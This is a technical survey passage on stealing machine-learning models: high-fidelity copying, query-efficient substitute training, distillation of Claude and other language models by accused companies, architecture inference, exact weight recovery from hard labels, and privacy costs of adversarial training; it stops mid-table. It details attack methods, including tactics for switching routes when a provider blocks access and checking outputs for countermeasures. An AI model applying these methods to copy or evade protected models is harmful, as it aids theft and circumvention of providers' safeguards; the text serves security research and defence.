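Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two aims in copying a model in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A copy has high accuracy if it gives the right answers, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the target model, including the wrong ones. They measure fidelity as agreement, the share of inputs that the copy and the target label the same way.

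Suppose a spam filter labels ten emails and gets emails 1 and 2 wrong. The table shows how three copies might do on the same emails.

| Copy | Emails it mislabels | Accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 3 and 4 | 80% | 60% |
| C | None | 100% | 80% |

Copy B is as accurate as the target but classifies four out of ten emails differently. Copy C is the best filter of the three, but it is a worse copy than A because it doesn't repeat the target's mistakes.

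A competitor would want C, while a spammer looking for messages the target wrongly accepts would want A. Someone planning to run membership inference on the copy would also want A, because membership inference depends on how the target treats particular records.

### Why queries near the boundary are efficient

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled instead of receiving a fixed set of labelled examples. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* treats copying a model as active learning in which the target model supplies the labels. Any method that can learn a type of model from inputs it generates itself can therefore copy models of that type with the same number of queries.

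The simplest case is a model with a single cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1. Finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels with randomly chosen inputs, but only 10 with bisection.

With more features, most random queries still don't improve the copy, because it already gives the same label as the target. Suppose the target is the two-feature classifier with the boundary 3a + 4b = 10, and the attacker's current copy has the boundary 3a + 3b = 10. Both label (4, 4) positive, so querying that point doesn't help correct the copy. At (1, 2), the copy's score is −1 and the target's is 1, so the target's answer shows that the copy's boundary is wrong. The two models disagree only at points between the two lines, and these points get closer to the copy's boundary as the copy improves.

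The attacker can't see the target's boundary but can calculate the copy's score for any input. One method in the same paper generates random inputs, queries the target only with the one whose score on the copy is nearest zero, retrains the copy and repeats. On kernel support vector machines, a type of classifier with a curved boundary, this method was 5 to 224 times as efficient as an earlier attack.

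An adversarial sample that fools the copy is a good query to send to the target because it usually lies just across the copy's boundary. If the target's label changes too, the target's boundary runs between the original input and the sample. If the label doesn't change, the copy's boundary is probably too close to the original. The attacker can use either result to improve the copy.

An active-learning attack needed 900 queries to recover the boundary of a 64-feature linear model almost exactly from hard labels. That is about 14 queries per feature, roughly what bisection would take. The 900 queries would have cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices at the time.

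### Training a substitute for a neural network

Neural networks are harder to copy, and attackers usually settle for an approximation. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute network from hard labels as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute. A standard image network will do, even if the target's design is different.
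3. Send the inputs to the target and record the labels.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. Make a new input from each existing one by shifting every feature slightly, in the direction that changes the substitute's confidence. Add the new inputs to the set and go back to step 3.

If the target gave input x the label y, and F is the substitute's confidence in y, the new input in step 5 is

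x + λ × sign(∂F/∂x)

where λ is the size of the shift, and the sign is +1 for features that raise the confidence and −1 for features that lower it.

In the two-feature classifier, (2, 1.5) is positive. If the substitute has learned that both features count towards "positive", the sign is +1 for each. With λ = 0.1, the new input is (2.1, 1.6), and the target's score rises from 2 to 2.7. This moves the input away from the boundary, to a point that active learning would not select. Papernot and colleagues later improved the method by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. With λ = −0.1, the new input is (1.9, 1.4), and the score falls to 1.3.

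On a digit-reading network, this change raised agreement from 78 to 89 percent after nine rounds. Moving towards the boundary may explain part of the gain. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the change also helps because repeated shifts in one direction would eventually push pixel values outside the permitted range.

The set of inputs doubles in each round, so 100 starting images lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Limiting each later round to 400 new inputs reduced the ten-round total to 3,600, though the substitute's agreement with the digit-reading network fell to 83 percent. Decision trees were harder to copy. The substitutes agreed with a decision tree on at most 63 percent of digits, perhaps because the tree's answers change in sudden jumps.

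To test the attack on a real service, Papernot and colleagues had the company MetaMind train a digit-classifying network on data they uploaded. The service returned only labels. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the researchers trained a substitute that classified 67 percent of test digits correctly. MetaMind's network mislabelled 79 percent of the adversarial samples made on this substitute. In attacks that used only 800 queries, digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96 and 89 percent of the adversarial samples. The attack could alter each pixel by 30 percent of its range, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit in the image experiments described earlier, so the changes were probably visible even though people could still read the digits.

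In this attack, the attackers copied the model so that they could make adversarial samples. They trained the substitute by querying the target with shifted digits, which the target didn't have to mislabel for the copying to work.

### How good a trained copy can get

Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also training the copy on images they never sent to the target, using labels that the copy itself predicted. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network that was 95.75 percent accurate.

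| Queries | Accuracy, queried images only | Accuracy, with unqueried images | Agreement, with unqueried images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.4% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 73.5% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 86.5% | 93.3% | 94.0% |

With the extra images, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 did without them. But the attacker in this test had all 50,000 of the target's training images and lacked only the labels. A real attacker would have to find similar images elsewhere.

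They also copied a much larger model, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images, by using it to label about 1.3 million public photographs. The best copy had the right answer among its top five guesses 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent for the target. The same network design trained on the photographs' public labels reached 93.7 percent, so querying the target gained 0.6 percentage points over labels that anyone could download. The target's answers would help more in a field where nobody has published labelled data.

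Random variation in training puts a different limit on fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact training images and settings of a target model that classified clothing images. The attacker's copies agreed with the target on 93.4 percent of test images. Models trained on the same data still differ because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Even when the copy repeated the target's random choices, agreement reached only 93.7 percent, because graphics processors introduce small variations in the computation.

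The target was about 90 percent accurate. A copy with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would agree with it on only 81 or 82 percent of images, so these copies had reproduced many of the target's mistakes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4 percent as the maximum fidelity reached in that study. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of a house-number classifier agreed with its target on 97.6 percent of test images, so 93.4 percent isn't a general limit.

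Agreement fell to 67 percent on adversarial samples made against the clothing classifier and to 60 percent on random noise. A copy can therefore match its target on nearly all ordinary images and still be unreliable on the inputs that matter most in evasion. To match the target on every input, an attacker has to calculate the target's weights instead of training a copy.

### Large-scale copying of language models

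By 2026, the main dispute over copying was about distilling language models, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but many forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. That averages around 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

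The prompts Anthropic describes were ordinary tasks in coding, data analysis and using software tools. Some were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives another model more to learn from than the answer alone. Others were requests to grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores that can guide another model's training. A single prompt could look harmless, but Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

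Anthropic's account describes no use of adversarial samples. The companies apparently wanted accuracy rather than fidelity, so Claude's mistakes would have been poor training material. Language models also return far more than a label. A customer who asks for a worked solution receives hundreds of words of text and can train a model on them without locating a decision boundary.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory, which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to the advisory's executive summary, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The summary lists three tactics: extracting written reasoning, switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and checking the answers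 for signs of countermeasures. The companies also bought access through resellers called "transfer stations".

Later that month, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI, too, had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. China had meanwhile warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Martindale also describes a method that is harder to stop, in which a company sends no queries itself but buys conversations that other people have had with a model.

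These are accusations by competitors and a rival government. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it did not publish the records. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it favours restrictions on chip exports and argues that the findings support them. The agencies' advisory supports the claim that large-scale copying took place. It is less clear how much the copying improved the companies' models. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on copied capabilities, but gives no measurement.

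### Inferring architecture and training settings

An attacker may want to know how a model was built without copying it. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes a metamodel, which is a model trained to infer a digit classifier's design from its answers. The researchers trained classifiers with different designs and settings, then used 5,000 of them to train the metamodel and 1,000 others to test it.

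The metamodel predicted twelve attributes. Some concerned architecture, such as the number of layers, and others concerned training, such as the algorithm that adjusted the weights. The table gives its average accuracy across all twelve.

| Queries | What the target returns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | Nothing | 34.9% |
| 100 ordinary digits | Predicted label | 39.5% |
| 100 ordinary digits | Least likely label | 54.4% |
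| 100 ordinary digits | All confidences | 73.4% |
| One crafted image per attribute | Predicted label | 52.7% |
| 100 crafted images | All confidences | 80.1% |

Good classifiers nearly all label ordinary digits correctly, so their hard labels reveal little about how they were built. Oh and colleagues therefore adjusted the pixels of a digit until classifiers with a max-pooling layer tended to label it "1" and classifiers without one tended to label it "0". Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. With a single query, the finished image correctly identified whether an unfamiliar classifier used max-pooling in 94.8 percent of cases, compared with half for guessing.

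The attacker needs the weights of the practice classifiers to design the image, but only a hard label from the target. The image no longer looks like a natural digit, so it hardly matters whether "1" is a mistake. The attacker instead reads the label as a code for information about the target.

With 100 crafted images and all the confidences, the metamodel identified the training algorithm 79 percent of the time and the number of examples per training step 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing in each case. It also identified, 96 percent of the time, whether a classifier had trained on the whole digit collection, a particular half or a particular quarter. Guessing among these seven possibilities would be correct 14 percent of the time. The attacker already had every digit in the collection, so this did not reveal the contents of an unknown dataset.

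A real target may differ from every classifier used to train the metamodel. Oh and colleagues tested this by, for example, training the metamodel on shallow networks and testing it on deeper ones. In predicting the other attributes, the metamodel kept 81 percent of its advantage over guessing in that test, and 70 percent when both the training algorithm and the number of examples per training step were unfamiliar. If guessing is right 35 percent of the time and the metamodel's normal accuracy is 80 percent, keeping 70 percent of the advantage means an accuracy of 35 + 0.7 × 45 = 66.5 percent.

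These tests were still fairly easy, because every network had the same basic layout and the same task. Training 10,000 of them took 40 days on one graphics processor, and large models would take far longer. *DREAM* (2024) relaxes the assumption that the attacker can train practice models on the target's own data. It looks for signs of a model's design that stay the same across different types of data, though the attacker still needs data whose classes overlap with the target's.

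Oh and colleagues also tested their metamodel on 19 published classifiers of ordinary photographs, from five families of architecture. With 100 queries, it identified the family of an unfamiliar network 90 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The metamodel had trained on the other members of each family, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new kind of architecture.

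Knowing the target's family made evasion slightly more successful. Adversarial samples made on networks from the predicted family caused errors 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent for samples made on a mixture of families and 100 percent for samples made using the target's weights.

### Traces of a model in adversarial samples

Someone who never queries a model can also learn about it from an adversarial sample. Many attacks use a model's weights to calculate which changes will mislead it, so the changes depend on how that model works. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether these changes reveal the model's design.

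They made adversarial samples against 135 image classifiers, using seven attack methods, and trained a small network to work backwards from a sample to the classifier. In one set of tests, all the classifiers had the same general architecture, and the network predicted three other attributes:

- the size of the image patches that the classifier's filters examine
- its activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input
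- the share of its weights that the researchers had set to zero.

Each attribute had three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time. The table shows the network's average accuracy when its input was the altered picture, an estimate of the alteration, or the exact alteration.

| Attack method | What the attack requires | Altered picture | Estimated alteration | Exact alteration |
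|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one large step) | Weights | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD (several small steps) | Weights | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| CW (search for a small change) | Weights | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| NES (estimates directions by querying) | Queries | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| Square (random search) | Queries | 39% | 44% | 44% |

An investigator who has the original picture can calculate the exact alteration by subtraction. Otherwise, a second network has to estimate the alteration by treating it as noise. The traces were strongest in attacks that use the model's weights and weakest in Square, whose random changes depend least on the model's internal workings.

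The results therefore give little support to the idea that attackers can learn about a model from the adversarial samples they make. An attacker who can run FGSM already has the model's weights and does not need to infer its filter size. Yao and colleagues instead have in mind an investigator who finds a sample and wants to know what tools the attacker used. If the attacker computed the noise pattern on a substitute, such as a pathology model, and used it against a hospital's model, the investigator would find traces of the substitute, not the hospital's model.

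If someone with a private model's weights published adversarial samples made against it, outsiders might be able to use the method to learn something about the model's design without access to it. They would need to train the network on samples from similar models and attacks, because it did much worse on unfamiliar attack methods. It did better when the new method resembled one in its training data, and training on several methods helped with every attack except Square. Yao and colleagues report a similar pattern for unfamiliar architectures.

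They also found that the samples most likely to fool other models were the hardest to trace. Classifiers that differed only in how many weights were zero tended to be vulnerable to each other's adversarial samples, and the network often confused samples made on one with samples made on another. Samples made on classifiers with ReLU, a common activation function, transferred less well to classifiers with smoother ones, and the network rarely mixed up the two groups. Two models that respond to small input changes in nearly the same way share weaknesses and leave similar traces in the samples made on them.

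## Recovering exact weights from the decision boundary

For some neural networks, an attacker can calculate the exact weights instead of training an approximate copy. Cryptographers have led this work because the problem resembles breaking a cipher. Common ciphers and neural networks both alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. Both depend on secret numbers (the key or the weights) that an attacker can try to deduce by choosing inputs and studying the outputs.

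If the model returns only hard labels, the attacker can study only the decision boundary. For some networks, the boundary's shape is enough to determine almost every weight.

### Flat pieces and bends

Most of these attacks target networks whose neurons use ReLU. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero otherwise (it is "off"). As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its scores are linear functions of the input. The input space therefore consists of many regions, each with its own pattern of on and off neurons, and the decision boundary is flat within each region. The boundary usually bends where it passes from one region to another, because a neuron switches there.

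Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, which lie between the inputs and the final scores:

first neuron = max(0, 3a + 4b)

second neuron = max(0, 2a + b − 5)

The network adds the two results and labels the input "low" if the sum is below 10, "medium" if it is between 10 and 15, and "high" if it is above 15. The boundary between "low" and "medium" has three straight pieces, listed here in order of increasing a.

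| Part of the boundary | Neurons that are on | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to (2, 1) | First | 3a + 4b = 10 |
| From (2, 1) to (12, −9) | Both | 5a + 5b − 5 = 10, or a + b = 3 |
| Beyond (12, −9) | Second | 2a + b − 5 = 10, or 2a + b = 15 |

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, distinguish three kinds of point:

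- A **transition point** lies on the decision boundary, as (0, 2.5) does.
- A **critical point** is an input at which some neuron is about to switch. At (0, 5), for example, the second neuron's total is exactly 0.
- A **dual point** is both, as (2, 1) is.

Someone who sees only labels can detect the switch at (2, 1), because the boundary bends there, but not at (0, 5), where the label is "high" all around.

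### Calculating one neuron's weights

The attacker starts without any of these equations. Carlini and colleagues' method would recover the second neuron as follows:

1. Choose two random inputs with different labels and bisect between them to find a transition point.
2. Step away in a random direction, bisect back to the boundary, and draw a line through the two transition points. Follow the line until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there, at the dual point (2, 1).
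3. Measure the slope of the boundary on each side of the bend. On one side, raising a by 0.01 means lowering b by 0.0075 to stay on the boundary, so the two inputs count in the ratio 3:4.
4. Find another bend caused by the same neuron. The boundary between "medium" and "high" has one at (1, 3).
5. Draw the line through (2, 1) and (1, 3), which is 2a + b = 5. The neuron's total is zero along this line, so its weights are in the ratio 2:1, and its constant is −5 on the same scale.

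With more inputs, a bend is an edge where two flat pieces meet, and the slopes from step 3 give its direction. With three inputs, the edge is a line, and the neuron switches between active and inactive at a plane that contains this line. One edge leaves the plane free to rotate around it, but a second edge fixes the plane.

The attacker also has to work out which bends belong to the same neuron. With three inputs, the bends are edges, and the attacker can test whether two edges lie in one plane. Edges from the same neuron do, while unrelated edges almost never do. This test is impossible with two inputs, because the bends are points and any two points lie on a line. A similar test works with thousands of inputs, but it is slow if the attacker applies it to every pair of bends.

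The line 2a + b = 5 doesn't show on which side the second neuron is active, so its weights and constant could still be (2, 1, −5) or (−2, −1, 5). The first neuron's bends at (12, −9) and (16, −12) lie on the line 3a + 4b = 0, so its weights are in the ratio 3:4. Where the second neuron is off, only the first affects the label, so the boundary must be parallel to that line. This happens where 2a + b is below 5, so the second neuron is off there and active where 2a + b is above 5, which gives (2, 1, −5).

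This shortcut works in the first layer of most networks, where there are fewer neurons than inputs. For deeper layers, Carlini and colleagues use a statistical test. From a dual point, they walk along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. A neuron that is on passes changes to later layers, so the next bend should usually come sooner on the side where the neuron is on. The test is often wrong for a single dual point, so they take a majority vote over many. About 100 dual points give 99 percent confidence in the sign if each vote is right 65 percent of the time, but they need about 1,000 if each is right only 55 percent of the time.

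Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input, treat that output as the input to the second layer, and repeat the procedure layer by layer. Deeper layers require more dual points, because when a neuron is off, the attacker can't measure the weights of its connections to the next layer. In Carlini and colleagues' test network, a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later ones could require millions.

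### What labels can't determine

Some changes to a network never affect its labels, so an attacker can't detect them. In the example, swapping the two neurons has no effect. Doubling the second neuron's numbers from (2, 1, −5) to (4, 2, −10) also has no effect if the network halves the neuron's output before adding it to the sum. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the labels either. The attacker therefore aims for a network that gives the same labels, even if its numbers or their order differ.

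The attacker can ignore a neuron that never turns on, because it has no effect. A neuron that is always on is a bigger problem, because it affects the labels without bending the decision boundary. If the example network accepted only positive inputs, the first neuron would always be on, and the attacker could not reach the bends at (12, −9) and (16, −12).

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that neurons that rarely switch on or off become a serious obstacle in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fed them random inputs. The number of queries needed to see a layer's most rarely switching neurons switch grew exponentially with the layer's depth. Leaving out even one neuron that is always on creates errors in the layers after it.

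They infer the missing neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The recovered network then gives the right labels as long as that neuron is on, which it almost always is.

### From exact scores to hard labels

Earlier attacks needed the network's raw scores to 64-bit precision. With these, an attacker can detect a critical point anywhere, because the slope of the scores changes there even if the label does not. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these changes in slope to recover weights up to their signs, but the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and others found a much faster way to recover the signs.

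*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports that the researchers behind these attacks regarded hard labels as a defence, and it describes the first attack to overcome that defence. The attack handles only two classes, and its computation grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k), where n is the number of hidden neurons and k the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, a network with four hidden neurons takes about 17 million steps and one with ten takes about 5 × 10³⁴. The largest networks it recovered had four hidden neurons.

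Carlini and colleagues' method using dual points handles any number of classes. They say its running time is polynomial, growing as a fixed power of the network's size. Ito and colleagues' findings suggest that this isn't true for every deep network. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters (weights and constants) and 832 hidden neurons in four layers. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours, and finding the signs took another 8.5. They got every sign right and usually recovered the weights to at least 18 bits of precision.

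An outsider could not have done the same, because the demonstration took three shortcuts:

- It calculated the slopes of the boundary from the network's internal gradients, which takes far less time than measuring them with queries.
- It left out the work of grouping the bends by neuron. Comparing a million dual points with one another would have taken weeks by Carlini and colleagues' own estimate.
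- It attacked each layer as if the attacker already knew all the previous layers perfectly.

The demonstration is good evidence that the separate steps work on a fairly large network. It did not show whether they would work together using only labels, which was uncertain because small errors in one layer carry over to the next.

### Faster grouping

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) removed most of the work of grouping bends by neuron. At a bend, the slopes on the two sides differ only because of the neuron that switched, so the attacker can estimate the direction of that neuron's weights from a single bend. The attacker takes the direction perpendicular to one flat piece and removes the part of it that is perpendicular to the other piece. In the two-input example, the estimate at (2, 1) points along (4, −3), which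 is far from the direction of the true weights, (2, 1). But in hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the removal takes away little of the neuron's own direction. Bends with nearly parallel estimates probably belong to the same neuron.

The new test compares two estimates with one short calculation, whereas the older test requires a large matrix computation for every pair of bends. On the first layer of Carlini's image classifier, the older test took 11.8 hours to group 200 dual points, and the new one took less than a second. For 2,000 points, the new test took about a minute, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the older one would have taken 847 hours.

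They then attacked two smaller networks, using only labels to find the bends, group them and calculate the weights. The first was a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The second was a modern version of LeNet-5, an image network from 1998, that used ReLU and max-pooling.

| Target | What they recovered | Hours | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, layer 1 | All 64 neurons | 0.05 | 21 million |
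| Digit classifier, layer 2 | All 64 neurons | 4.2 | 1.8 billion |
| Digit classifier, layer 3 | 26 of 64 neurons | 6.6 | 4.9 billion |
| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | All weights | 12.65 | 2.1 billion |

In the digit-classifier experiments, Chen and colleagues recovered the weights only up to sign. They also supplied the true weights of the earlier layers at each stage, because Carlini's voting method got some of the signs in the deeper layers wrong.

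The LeNet-5 attack did not need this help. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights all over the image, so bends caused by neurons at different positions give information about the same few weights. The two convolutional layers have only 2,550 weights in total, not counting constants, and the attack did not cover the fully connected layers that follow. An earlier attack by the same group on the same part of LeNet-5 used raw scores and needed about 164 million queries, so returning only labels raised the number of queries about 13-fold in this case.

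### A complete recovery from labels

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They attacked four networks trained on images of digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1 percent of random inputs.

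Ito and colleagues' main advance was a way to find the signs without further queries. In the two-input example, the boundary at (2, 1) follows the ratio 3:4 when the second neuron is off and 5:5 when it is on. The second ratio includes the neuron's own weights, since (3, 4) + (2, 1) = (5, 5). In a large network, the direction perpendicular to the boundary therefore tends to align more closely with the neuron's weights, or with their exact opposite, on the side where the neuron is on. They compare the two sides over many bends they have already collected.

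They tested this on a larger digit classifier, using 50 bends per neuron and supplying the other information an attacker would need. The new method got 506 of 510 signs right, while Carlini's voting method got 337 right from the same bends. Voting was at a disadvantage in this test because it normally needs 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

The recovered networks agreed with the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The trained copies of a clothing classifier described earlier agreed with their target on only 60 percent of random noise, though the networks were different. Ito and colleagues do not report agreement on real images, but it should also be high because the recovered weights were very close to the originals.

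Carlini and colleagues had already carried out a complete attack from labels, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues point out that this network was never trained and that its specially chosen weights make the signs much easier to find.

### How close these attacks are to deployed models

The number of queries is the most obvious obstacle. Ito and colleagues used about 5.3 billion for each network with four hidden layers, which has about 13,500 parameters. For six hidden layers, which add only about 500 parameters, they used 106 billion, because they collected 20 times as many bends. Each bend required roughly 265,000 queries, mostly to measure the slopes for all 784 inputs.

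At the commercial price mentioned earlier for membership inference, 25 cents for 2,500 queries, the smaller attack would cost about $530,000 and the larger one $10.6 million. At 1,000 queries per second, the smaller attack would take about two months and the larger one more than three years. Given how much information a label can carry, an attack on the smaller network could in principle need only about 130,000 queries, so better methods could greatly reduce the cost and time.

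Limited precision may be harder to overcome. The attacks assume that the network calculates with high precision and accepts any numbers as input. An ordinary image file allows only 256 levels for each colour value, so bisecting on one value would have to stop after eight steps, much too early to measure a slope accurately. A service that accepts only image files, or rejects values outside a normal range, would block the attacks in their present form.

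An attacker who can send any numbers also doesn't need queries that look like real data. Ito and colleagues began their searches from random noise, which has no correct label, so it makes little sense to say the network misclassified it. Such inputs are adversarial samples only in the broadest sense, and "crafted queries" is a better name for them.

The attacker also has to know the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. An attack such as Oh and colleagues' metamodel might supply part of this for a simple network, but any mistake would probably ruin the calculation. Many current models, including most large language models, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their boundaries curve gradually and have no sharp bends for the attacker to find. Chen and colleagues cite recent attacks on networks with other activation functions, so this obstacle may not last.

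Kurian and Aysu presented Train to Defend as the first defence against this kind of weight recovery. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it.

For now, exact weight recovery most threatens small ReLU networks that accept arbitrary numerical inputs and unlimited queries. For a large commercial model, training an approximate copy would be far cheaper than recovering the exact weights.

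## What each defence protects

A model's owner may want to protect the correctness of its labels, the confidentiality of its training records, or the model itself. Most defences protect only one of these, and some weaken another. The best-studied example is adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial samples, which can make training records easier to identify.

### Protecting correct labels

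In adversarial training, the owner attacks the model while it is still learning. At each step, the training program looks for small changes to the training records that make the model err, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered records correctly. If r is the largest change allowed, the aim is to minimise the average, over all training records x, of

the largest loss at any x + δ, where the size of δ is at most r

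The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Ordinary training considers only the loss at x itself.

In the two-feature classifier with the boundary 3a + 4b = 10, the point (2, 1.5) is positive and lies 0.4 from the boundary. If r is 0.5, an attacker could move it across the boundary, so the training program counts it as an error and shifts the boundary. Moving the line to 3a + 4b = 9.5 puts the point 0.5 away. Because a straight line moves as a whole, new records on the same side also end up farther from it. But a deep network can bend its boundary around individual training records. Members may then end up much farther from the boundary than non-members, a difference that membership inference exploits.

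### Whether adversarial training exposes training records

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences of this kind. Three train the model on adversarial samples, and three train it to reduce a provable limit on the harm that any small change to an input could do. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The membership tests used equal numbers of members and non-members.

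| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pictures | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 95.0 | 87.3 |
| Accuracy on attacked training pictures | 0 | 96.1 |
| Accuracy on attacked new pictures | 0 | 46.6 |
| Membership accuracy, using unaltered pictures | 57.4 | 74.9 |
| Membership accuracy, using attacked pictures | 50.9 | 75.7 |

The one-query baseline described earlier, which calls a picture a member whenever the model labels it correctly, helps explain these figures. Against the adversarially trained model, it would be right about 56 percent of the time with unaltered pictures. With attacked pictures, this rises to about 75 percent, because the model correctly labels 96 percent of attacked members but only 47 percent of attacked non-members. The model had learned to resist attacks mainly on the pictures it trained on, so a correct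 label on an adversarial sample indicates membership, as it does in OSLO.

Song and colleagues needed the model's weights to make the adversarial pictures, but their attack worked almost as well using only the model's confidence in the unaltered pictures. They also removed 60 training pictures, ten at a time, and retrained the model each time. The removals changed the adversarially trained model's confidence more than the ordinary model's, which supports the explanation that adversarial training increases the influence of individual records.

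Allowing larger changes during training increased the leak. Membership inference accuracy was 66.5 percent with a limit of 2/255, 72.4 percent at 4/255 and 75.7 percent at 8/255. The effect also appeared outside image classification, on smartphone motion data, where the best attack's accuracy rose from 55.4 to 60.1 percent.

Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, was the one clear exception. The three defences with provable limits reduced membership accuracy on it from 57.1 percent to between 50.6 and 52.7 percent. These models classified only 75 to 90 percent of their own training pictures correctly, so they had not learned the training set well enough to reveal much about it. The same defences increased leakage on a smaller set of face photographs, which the models could fit closely.

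Song and colleagues then added a penalty that encourages a model to respond similarly to ordinary and attacked pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on attacked new pictures rose from 68.1 to 78.7 percent, while membership accuracy fell from 64.5 to 51.5 percent, below that of the undefended model. Better robustness therefore doesn't always mean worse privacy. However, ordinary accuracy also fell, from 90.9 to 87.0 percent, and on the face photographs the penalty removed less than half of the extra leakage.

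Hayes (2020) proved in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* that adversarial training can increase or decrease leakage. The proof concerns a linear classifier that separates two classes scattered around opposite averages. Adversarial training in effect subtracts the change an attacker is permitted to make to each feature from that feature's average before choosing the sign of its weight. If little remains, a few records can decide the sign, so the classifier depends heavily on which records it trained on. Whether this happens depends on the size of the permitted change and the number of training records. Hayes reports that both factors matter in image classifiers too.

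These early studies measured average accuracy and usually used a single threshold for all records. Hayes found that setting a separate threshold for each record changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But average accuracy doesn't show how many people an attack can identify with confidence.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeated the comparison with the full version of LiRA, in which the attacker trains some shadow models with the candidate record and others without it, then calculates which group the target model resembles. Suppose the models trained with the record give it an average score of 5, the others give it an average of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the record a score of 4.5, that score is e³, or about 20, times as likely to come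 from a model in the first group as from one in the second.

LiRA found far more members than simpler tests did at a low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA found 25.7 percent of members, while a single confidence threshold found 0.08 percent, no better than guessing. Their overall accuracy was closer, at 80.3 percent for LiRA and 75.6 percent for the threshold.

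For each training method, Li and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of 60,000 pictures. They attacked ten of these and used the rest as shadow models. The table gives averages in percent. "Members found" is the share of training pictures the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. PGD is the usual form of adversarial training, TRADES balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, and AWP also trains the model to tolerate small changes to its own weights.

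| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy on new pictures | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: accuracy on new pictures | CIFAR-100: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 0 | 8.2 | 70.3 | 0 | 34.2 |
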